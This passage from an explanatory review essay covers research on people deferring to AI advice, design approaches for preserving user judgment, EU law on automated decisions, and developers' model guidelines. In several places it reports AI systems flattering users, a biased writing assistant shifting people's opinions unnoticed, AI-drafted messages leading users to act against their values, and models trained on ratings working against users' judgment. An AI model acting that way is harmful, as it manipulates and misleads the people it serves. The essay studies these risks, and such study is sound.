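The researchers conclude that people were deferring, because a recommendation without reasons persuaded them about as well as one with reasons. But people turned against advice that was obviously silly. The researchers think people check only whether advice "seems good enough" and accept it unless they spot a warning sign. They add that Krügel and colleagues independently found that giving reasons made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

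The case for selling the laptop at the higher price is obvious, so people who saw only the recommendation may instead have supplied the reason themselves. They would then have changed their minds because of that reason, even though AdviceAI never mentioned it. A stronger test would use a reason that few people think of unaided. If advice persuaded people equally well whether or not it included that reason, the case that they were deferring would be much more convincing.

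The shifts were also modest. In the groups that saw good reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25 to 17, which is still on the generous side. One piece of advice about a laptop won't make most people abandon their principles. But the people with AdviceAI changed their answers after a few minutes with an unfamiliar program, and from that we can infer little about the effect of consulting the same adviser every day for years.

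### Handing over personal decisions

In laboratory studies, researchers give participants advice. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) instead studied what people ask AI of their own accord. They analysed about 68,000 messages from two public collections and 140,000 that 52 Americans donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories.

Cheng and colleagues say that a person uses AI as an oracle when she asks it to make a judgment or decision for her, or to write a personal message for her. One example is asking "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" If she asked which factors might make the criticism fair, she would not be using AI as an oracle, because she would still have to decide for herself whether it was fair. A language model sorted the messages into these types, and two human experts each agreed with it on a little over 70% of a test sample with nine categories.

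In the public collections, more than 90% of people's questions were of the oracle type when they wanted to understand someone or judge whether something was right. When they were choosing what to do, about 45% asked for a decision and the rest asked for options or approaches. The first figure is less alarming given that people ask each other the same kind of question. Someone who asks a friend "Am I being unreasonable?" may want to talk it through, and few people would ask the friend to list several perspectives on their conduct.

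Among the people who donated their histories, the odds that a personal question was of the oracle type rose by about 40% a year, and the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year. The share of oracle questions among all their messages did not clearly change, partly because donors asked AI to write fewer personal messages for them. The larger public collection, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, showed no overall trend.

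Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common type of request to AI. Asking for a decision was the most common type overall, but it came third in their own accounts. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, and 25 said the amount was about right. Nineteen said they meant to use it less as an oracle. One explained that under stress, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me." The donors all used AI regularly for personal matters, so they aren't representative of users in general.

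A chatbot's behaviour may also affect what people ask it. In data from a three-week experiment with 1,015 people, oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that flattered its users, 5.5% to one that contradicted them and 4.4% to one that did neither. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about. Oracle questions made up 20% of messages from people who thought they were talking to AI and 11% from those who thought they were talking to a human. Both groups were talking to AI, but the researchers had told the AI posing as a human to act like one, so its behaviour may explain part of the difference.

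These figures measure what people asked, and someone can ask for a decision and then ignore it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of what happened next. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. The conversations are from one week in December 2025, and language models classified them so the researchers didn't have to read users' messages.

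Sharma and colleagues count a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to believe something false, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself. For example, a woman who wants to protect a local forest but has no time to write to the council might ask an AI to draft her comment. If the draft reflects her position, she has lost nothing that matters. If it supports the developers and she sends it unread, her action doesn't express her values, although she still knows what they are.

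Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's wording unchanged. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, so people may not object at the time to something they would later regret.

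Evidence of actual harm was rarer. About 0.048% of conversations (roughly 700) contained signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, and about 0.018% (roughly 270) contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

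The researchers found no case in which someone's value judgments had actually become distorted. But this kind of harm is the hardest to detect from a conversation, because someone who has adopted an AI's values without noticing sees nothing to regret and would sincerely describe those values as her own.

The two studies of real use give very different impressions mainly because they count different things. People often ask AI to judge or decide personal matters for them, but the conversations seldom contain clear evidence that this has gone badly. Neither study can show how often people weighed the answer before acting on it.

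### Whether people lose the skill

People who defer to machine advice may still be able to judge for themselves. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they had feedback and a reward, so they evidently hadn't lost the ability to check. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly conclude from the effect of money in their experiments that AI changed people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to.

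A lasting loss would take longer to appear. To detect one, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after a long period of using it, and preferably compare them with people who hadn't used it. The experiments on film questions, puzzles and laptops don't do this. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who reported that doctors who repeatedly rely on AI recommendations in endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera) can become worse at diagnosis without them. This is a reason to take the risk seriously in other work, but it doesn't show that asking a chatbot about relationships will make people worse at thinking about them.

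Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use satellite navigation have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. They worry about the loss of skills that people need to see their situation accurately, know what they care about and act on it. For example, losing the ability to work out whether you want to stay in your marriage would matter more than losing your sense of direction.

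Such a loss would also be harder to measure, because nobody can count the wrong answers someone gives about her own marriage the way a hospital can count the growths its doctors miss. Researchers could test parts of the skill without judging whether her decision was right, such as whether she notices missing information or can explain her decision to a friend. If people did worse on such tests after a year of asking AI what to do, that would be good evidence of harm, even if every decision the AI had made for them was sound.

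## Whether design and rules can keep the decision with the person

Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback and rewards suggests that how far people judge for themselves depends partly on conditions others can change. Designers can build a tool that prompts users for their reasons before it comments, or one that rules out only the worst options. Lawmakers can require that a human be able to overrule the tool.

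### Working from the user's own reasons

Most advice tools recommend something and leave the user to react. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with a tool that starts from the user's plan. The researchers built a simulated trading website with 31 investment funds and asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Participants chose their first funds alone, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two assistants based on GPT-4o. At the press of a button, RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with comments added in bold. The researchers instructed ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds.

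| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 20 | 13 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 52% | 67% |

People traded somewhat differently with each assistant. With RecommendAI, 45% of their trades matched its suggestions, and with ExtendAI, 23% of their trades differed from the plan they had written. These figures aren't directly comparable, because someone may have intended a recommended trade all along or changed her plan without prompting. Both assistants led people to spread their money over more countries. The effect was slightly larger with ExtendAI, but with 21 participants the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred.

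ExtendAI suits people who already have a plan. Someone who doesn't know what is available may learn more from a recommendation, even if she rejects it. ExtendAI also isn't neutral. The researchers told it to comment on returns, risk and diversification, so a user who wanted to avoid arms manufacturers would have had to think of that herself.

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that only asks questions, much like the Socratic assistant. Its 128 users faced real decisions, such as whether to have a child, buy a home or leave a job. They first wrote down their thoughts on their own, then answered at least ten questions from the chatbot.

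The chatbot sorts a user's thoughts into feelings and values, outside facts and constraints, and past experience. Each category gets one point per thought and one per supporting detail. Suppose a woman thinking of moving abroad writes two thoughts about salary and rent, with three details between them, and one thought about missing her sister. Outside facts get five points, feelings get one and experience gets none. The chatbot may ask about the neglected category ("What did you learn from earlier moves?") or about a thought she has barely developed, such as missing her sister.

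Half of the users talked to a simpler chatbot with the same language model and the same goals but no scoring. They answered mostly in analytical language, while users of the scoring version mixed analytical, emotional and intuitive language more evenly. In the scoring group, 72% agreed that the questions had helped them combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% in the other group.

The language result is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, and anyone who has just been asked about earlier moves will use the past tense. They also didn't ask anyone to make a decision, so the experiment can't show whether the questions led to better decisions. Ten users across both groups complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said they had expected advice.

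### Fewer options, or less help

A program can also rule out options without choosing among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built one that scores every option, rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, and keeps those within a set distance of the best. Suppose four options score 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0. A distance of 0.1 leaves two of them, and 0.15 leaves three. A distance of 1 leaves all four, and a distance of 0 leaves only the program's favourite. (The actual system adds a little randomness, which makes it easier to find the best distance.)

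In the experiment, 1,600 people fought a forest fire in a game by putting out one burning square at a time. They did best with a distance of about 0.1, scoring about 30% better than people playing unaided and about 2% better than the program playing alone. Players couldn't make a terrible move, but they could improve on the program's choice when several moves looked nearly as good. Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy game and want tests on real decisions.

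Removing options can make people feel less autonomous even when they remain in charge. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised simulated delivery drones through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, of which people could select six, four, two or one, depending on their group. The right action was always available. People with a single option naturally made fewer mistakes, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with two or more, and these differences grew over the ten emergencies.

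However, feeling autonomous doesn't reliably show who made the decision. Someone who chooses between two actions may feel in charge even though the program discarded four others before she could see them.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the options the same and varied the help. Participants chose exercise programmes for imaginary patients. For each patient, the system decided what kind of help to give, such as a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help only on request. It based this decision on how certain the AI was and how much the user liked effortful thinking, and it had learned which kind of help worked for whom from the records of 142 earlier users.

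The researchers trained one version of the AI to produce as many correct answers as possible and another to teach people as much as possible. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy version reliably produced more correct answers than the alternatives. Harvard's engineering school reports that people and the AI together often did better than either alone. The teaching version taught people more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among those who least liked effortful thinking.

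So a designer may build a different tool depending on whether the goal is for users to do well now or to manage without it later. Designers still face that choice if they leave users to ask for help, because people who disliked effortful thinking seldom asked.

### Sharing someone's values and recommending the opposite

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, looked at which advisers people would choose for themselves. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. Someone whose answers put caring for others above achievement would see advice like this from three AI advisers:

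- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because people will respect you for turning up.
- Stay home, because you can only look after a friendship for years if you don't exhaust yourself.

The last kind of adviser argued from the person's main value but recommended the option that seemed to conflict with it. People chose this adviser 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their value and their decision and 29% for the one that matched only their decision.

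Park and colleagues worked out each person's "favoured" option from the questionnaire and didn't ask what she would actually do, so their results don't show that people like to have their decisions challenged. A woman who values friendship may already want to stay home, and the last adviser gives her a kind reason for it. They also didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered. An adviser could use this method to broaden someone's thinking or, if dishonest, to sell her something.

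The results on delegation are easier to interpret. Participants considered six new tasks, such as screening job applicants or responding to an apology. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when an adviser would only give its opinion and 38% of the time when it would act for them. People with clearer priorities among their values were more likely to refuse to consult any of the advisers. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many people who would welcome an adviser's opinion would not let it act for them.

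### Which results apply to contested matters

In most of these experiments, the researchers scored people's choices against a standard they had set. Each drone had a correct action, each patient had a best available exercise programme, players did better when fewer trees burnt, and investors had been told to diversify. The experiments therefore show how to combine people and programs when everyone agrees on what counts as success.

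Narrowing the options depends most heavily on that agreement. Straitouri and colleagues could find the best distance because they could see which setting saved the most trees. If five patients need a hospital's one free bed, there is no agreed score to maximise. A program that greys out three of them has already made part of the decision, and the doctor only chooses between the other two. The program could still remove patients for reasons nobody disputes, such as no longer needing the bed.

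The other designs carry over better because they work without a known right choice. A chatbot can ask a doctor for her reasons before commenting, or point out that she hasn't mentioned how long each patient has waited. Designers could optimize an adaptive system for something other than accuracy, such as whether a user can still explain her decision a week later. That would probably be hard, because Buçinca and colleagues struggled to improve learning even on a task with correct answers.

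### Competence and authenticity

A tool can leave every choice to its user and still weaken her ability to choose. It can also change what she wants. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) treat the first as damage to competence, the ability to make informed judgments in some field, and the second as damage to authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgments are the person's own. Someone can lose either part of autonomy in one field and keep it in others.

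Competence suffers immediately if a user can't tell when the tool is failing. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during a scan knows the image will be unreliable, but AI systems seldom give such clear signs of trouble. Competence can also decline gradually as the tool does more of the work. Buijsman and colleagues worry less about people losing skills such as mental arithmetic than about them losing the ability to make decisions and judge their quality.

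They suggest warning users when a case is unlike those the system was trained on, and having professionals regularly practise without the system. Better still, people and programs can do separate jobs. They describe a Swedish study of breast screening in which one radiologist and one AI system read each image independently, and patients had further tests if either found a possible cancer. This took less work than using two radiologists and detected more cancers. The radiologist also kept practising, because she made her own judgment instead of correcting the program's.

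Authenticity is harder to protect. Buijsman and colleagues recount an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts tended to take on its slant, as did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people must at least be able to notice a change in their values to judge whether it fits who they are. They recommend systems that adapt to each user's values and "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt reflection, though they acknowledge that friction needs more testing.

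Noticing a change in one's values isn't always enough. In Carlsmith's example, an altruist becomes an egoist by reading a novel, and she could see that she had changed and be pleased about it. A tool that adapts to a user's values also raises Lang's question of whether to serve the values the user had or the ones she now says she has.

### Limits on how far a tool may change its user

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit that influence rather than pretend it doesn't exist. Their model tracks the state of the world and the user's preferences and beliefs, all of which change in response to what the system does and how it presents things. The system tries to improve the user's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints.

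| Constraint | What it requires | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much | Which of them should give way |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she approves of what happened | When to ask her |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would otherwise have been | What "otherwise" means |
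| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't get worse | What evidence shows that she is wrong |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | If the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open | How unsure it has to be |

Bounded influence shows how such a rule could work. It limits the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it, both at any one time and in total over the whole period. Suppose a woman's willingness to work at weekends would stay at 3 out of 10 without the system, but rises to 4, 5 and 6 over three weeks with it. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the limits are 2 for any week and 5 in total, the system exceeds both in the third week.

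This limit on influence makes up for a weakness in reflective endorsement, which relies on a person's final preferences. A system could get someone to approve of anything by first changing what they value. The limit would make that harder, but it would also protect preferences that deserve to change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, for example, that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention works badly when they are addicted.

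The constraints don't determine which changes are improvements. A woman who works long hours for the sake of a family she hardly sees could remove the conflict by working less or by caring less about seeing them. Either change would make her more coherent. Kanwal and Tran suggest adjusting the lower-level goal, in this case work, to fit the deeper commitment. Many people would agree, but as with Mr. S.'s three repairs, coherence alone doesn't require it.

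Kanwal and Tran call the constraints normative choices and say that other sets are possible. They haven't tested the proposal. Any test would first have to measure preferences accurately enough to apply the constraints, which is difficult if, as Slovic argues, people often form their preferences while answering questions about them.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, tries to keep a human involved in decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. People have a right not to have a computer alone make such a decision about them unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand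 that a human step in.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. This makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The law therefore takes some account of whether people defer to the tool, and not only of who formally makes the decision.

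Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias.

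The Act, passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. Whichever date applies, most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so many high-risk systems in use in late 2026 don't yet have to comply. The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, so that companies could rely on the exception for contracts even where a human could have made the decision.

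Neither article gives much protection to someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. She makes the decision herself, so Article 22 doesn't apply, and a general chatbot isn't normally high-risk when people use it this way.

People may be penalised for overruling a system even where the law allows them to. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American program that estimates whether patients who ask for opioids are addicted. Its estimate can include painkillers that a patient bought for a pet. A doctor who knows about the pet can ignore the warning, but doctors who prescribe more than the program advises may be labelled over-prescribers and risk losing their licences. An employer or regulator who wants real oversight has to protect people who disagree with the system for good reasons.

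### When the human makes the result worse

Adding a human to an AI system often doesn't reduce errors, although Harvard SEAS notes that rules such as the AI Act assume it will. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives examples from baggage screening, face matching and medicine. In one study of lung scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system about 80%. People typically improve with help from such a system, but not to its level.

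Suppose a program gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and a doctor overrules it on 20 of them. If she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, about 16 of those 20 will have been right and four wrong. Overruling them replaces 16 right answers with wrong ones and corrects four errors, which leaves about 68 right. To improve on the program, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, even though it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases.

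In-Mind suggests that people overrule good systems because they want to contribute, underestimate how accurate the systems are and trust humans more. Someone who can't tell when a system is wrong can easily overrule it when it's right and accept its answer when it's wrong, so this is compatible with the experiments in which people accepted wrong answers from AI. A rule that gives her the final say helps her only if she also has information that the system lacks, or a warning about the cases it handles badly.

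These results are a good reason to limit how often people overrule a system with a proven record on a factual question. They don't show that the system should decide contested matters. In all of In-Mind's examples, "worse" means further from a right answer that someone could eventually check. Whether an 84-year-old should have a tumour removed depends partly on how she wants to spend the time she has left, and a program's success with scans is no evidence that it can judge that.

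The results also don't show that her doctor would judge it well. But some reasons to have a person decide don't depend on accuracy. The patient can make the decision her own, and if a hospital refuses someone a kidney, he can ask the person responsible to explain the decision and reconsider it.

The two kinds of question can often be separated. A program could estimate the patient's chance of surviving surgery, and her doctor would need a specific reason to change the figure, such as an illness missing from her records. The patient would then decide whether the operation was worth it. This works only if the estimate contains no hidden value judgment. An "expected benefit" measured in months of life, for example, would give no weight to pain or time in hospital, even if they mattered to the patient.

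### What developers say their models should do

Few laws govern how a chatbot discusses a user's marriage or vote, so developers' own guidelines matter. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its guidelines, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

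The word "ordinarily" allows for cases in which a user's request seems to conflict with her values. OpenAI sensibly wants its models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. But in those cases the model, like Lang's adviser, has to choose whether to follow the user's request or her values.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models deals with the user's reasoning more directly. Under it, Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The stated reason, which applies to any widely used adviser, is that nudging so many people in one direction could affect a whole society. The constitution permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code and not a programming lesson.

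Under its constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions such as abortion and, by default, not volunteer an opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. But a model still has to decide which questions are contested and which views a balanced answer should include. The rule is also easier to apply to abortion than to "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", where the user has asked for a verdict and may be annoyed not to get one.

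In these documents, the companies describe how they want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Users may give high ratings to conversations that could undermine their own judgment, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' study, so a company that trained its models to earn high ratings could work against its own guidelines. Outsiders could check for this by asking a model the same contested questions many times, in different words and from different users, and counting how often it gives a verdict without being asked for one and whether its answers always favor the same side.
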